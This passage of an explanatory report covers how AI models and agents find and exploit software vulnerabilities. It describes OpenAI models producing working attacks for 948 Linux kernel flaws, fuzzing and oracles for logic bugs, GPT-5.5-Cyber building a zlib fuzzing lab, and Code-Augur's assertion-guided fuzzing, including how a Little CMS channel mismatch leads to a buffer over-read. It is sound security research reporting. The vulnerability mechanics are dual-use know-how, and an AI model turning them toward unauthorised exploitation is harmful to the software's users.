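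*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Most of the finalists spent between $940 and $2,690 per vulnerability, including cloud computing. A similar amount of money per flaw therefore bought a much more demanding result in 2026. But the model, the software and the standard of success were all different, and OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on model calls as the seven finalists did together, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's design is better than theirs.

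A comparison between two OpenAI models is more informative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working attacks for 948 flaws and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for 166, with the same research scaffold. (OpenNET instead names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber as the models behind the 948, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) also names GPT-6 Cyber.) With the scaffold fixed, changing the model multiplied the result by

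948 / 166 ≈ 5.7.

Some of this increase may come from specialised training, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, the gap between GPT-6 Cyber (48.5%) and its security-tuned predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber (32.1%), was much smaller, though this is a different task.

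The Linux result is strong evidence that the same pipeline produces far more with a better model. Showing that the pipeline is unnecessary would require running GPT-6 Cyber on the kernel without it.

### Bugs that cause no crash

Every bug the finalists scored points for finding made a program crash or hang, but many bugs do neither. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should obey, such as not writing outside a buffer, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A sanitizer can enforce the first kind in any program but not the second, because nothing in memory looks wrong when someone votes twice.

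A fuzzer needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a program has behaved correctly. Fuzzers usually rely on crashes, which work as an oracle for any program but miss most bugs, according to course slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Coverage doesn't solve this problem, because a fuzzer may run the faulty line millions of times and discard every input if none causes a crash.

In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) describes a bug in a text-search library for Rust. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". Searching "zabb" should have returned the whole string, but an older version of the library returned only "b". Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle, meaning a way to check whether an answer is right. matklad recommends comparing a program's answers with known right ones, for example from a slower but simpler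 version of the same algorithm. matklad's own fuzzer found the bug and one other, although matklad knew in advance what to look for.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* reported tests of four ways to find logic bugs with language models. It defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Anthropic tested the methods on historical bugs and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best.

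This result supports the view that added tooling can be useless or even harmful. But it concerns logic bugs, where the finalists' tooling was least useful. If neither a fuzzer nor a sanitizer can tell a real bug from a false alarm, extra stages may only add more unverified judgments from the model. The result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to memory errors, where running the program clearly shows whether a bug is real.

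A model can sometimes supply the missing check. Anthropic helped develop an agent that reads a program's comments, function names and documentation, works out what should always be true, and writes tests for it. In the picture library, one rule might be that saving a picture and reopening it gives back the same title. A testing tool can then try many titles and report any that change, even if the program never crashes.

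Formal verification uses mathematical proofs to cover every possible input, not just those a tool tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A computer can check each step of such a proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, but still has to make sure the model proved the right property.

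### Models that build or direct a fuzzer

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes another 2026 experiment, part of Patch the Planet, a project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in more than 30 open-source projects. The engineers gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the compression library zlib and a class of dangerous bug to look for, but did not tell it how to search. The model set up a fuzzing campaign because it judged that people had already reviewed zlib too thoroughly for reading the code to be worth the effort.

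It compiled zlib with sanitizers, turned existing tests into seeds and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. It also compiled variants of the library to reach code that the normal build leaves out. OpenAI reports that this took less than a day, compared with an estimated several weeks or more for a person.

The finalists' scored challenges came with harnesses, so the teams did not have to write them, which is the hardest part of this work. Zlib also had an OSS-Fuzz harness, but the model's most successful harness found bugs in valid situations that the existing one did not create.

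The model also assessed which crashes mattered. An early crash was real but could occur only if a caller set up an extremely unlikely state, so the model recorded it as unreachable and moved on. Trail of Bits credit this partly to strict rules in the model's instructions about what counted as a reportable finding. The AIxCC final did not reward this kind of assessment.

The experiment shows that a model can now build much of a fuzzing system on request, but not how much the fuzzing added, because it covered one library and had no comparison run in which the same model only read the code. Trail of Bits gave no count of the findings because they were still going through private disclosure at the time.

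*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what a fuzzer can add to an agent. It starts from a weakness of ordinary agents, which usually move on after deciding that code is safe, without testing that decision. When they suspect a flaw, they write an input and run it, so they soon learn if the suspicion was wrong.

When the agent judges code to be safe, Code-Augur makes it write the assumption behind that judgment as an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the condition false. If it finds one, either the agent missed a vulnerability or its assumption was wrong but harmless. In the second case, the agent revises the assertion and the fuzzer runs again.

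An AIxCC challenge in Little CMS, a library for converting colours, shows the benefit. Two parts of the program must agree on how many values make up a pixel. One special setting skips the check for this, but an agent reading the code may well see the check and conclude that the code is safe. With the check skipped, an attacker can make one part expect 13 values and the other expect one, and the program later reads past the end of a 4-byte buffer.

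A plain fuzzer has to get through both phases of the program before anything crashes, and has no reason to treat the mismatch as progress. Code-Augur's agent can add the assertion that the two numbers are equal:

fmt.channels = cs.channels.

The fuzzer now only has to produce a mismatch, which happens much earlier than the crash. The agent identifies what matters, and the fuzzer tries combinations the agent did not consider.

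Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur with two models on flaws from AIxCC and from OSV, a public vulnerability database. They report that it found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

The wide range mixes different models, flaws and rival systems, so the 34% is the safer figure. The comparison with Claude Code is also one of the few that test an agent on the same flaws with and without added tools, though it measures the combined effect of the assertions and the fuzzer. The comparison with Atlantis is harder to interpret because Team Atlanta designed that system for thousands of processor cores and the models of 2025, so a laboratory test may understate its performance.

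### Do stronger models replace the tools or take them over?

These results could mean that stronger models make hand-built hybrids unnecessary. Team Atlanta's patching test, the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic's work on logic bugs all support this reading. So does OpenSSF's earlier comparison, in which fuzzers found only six of 304 flaws that an agent had missed.

The other reading is that models take over parts of the hybrid but still depend on running the program and on mechanical checks. This reading fits the evidence better for flaws that a computer can test for. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the harnesses that people used to write, but it still needed a fuzzer to run them and sanitizers to report the errors. OpenAI's Linux agents needed virtual machines to sort real flaws from false alarms. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says the foundation of automated defence is reproducible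 environments where agents can trigger a flaw and test a fix. The checks available for patches are weak, and even with the best pairing of agent and model, about one in five patches that passed them was wrong.

The detailed procedures that people wrote around the model, such as RoboDuck's fixed prompt to list three reasons after repeated failures, seem to be losing value, but they have not disappeared. OpenAI divided the Linux search into stages with specialised agents even though it had one of the strongest security models available. The Patch the Planet team also built a pipeline that learns patterns from old vulnerabilities, searches for similar ones, removes duplicates and has other agents judge the results before engineers confirm them. According to OpenAI, the team can reuse this pipeline on other projects. Both pipelines have much in common with the finalists' systems, but models now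 do more of the work in each step.

The added tools may also matter more to people who can't use the strongest models. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers it had approved. Code-Augur works with widely available models such as Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek, and Luo and colleagues present it as an alternative to specialised ones such as Claude Mythos. Nobody has yet measured whether Code-Augur would keep its advantage over a plain coding agent with a model as strong as Mythos.
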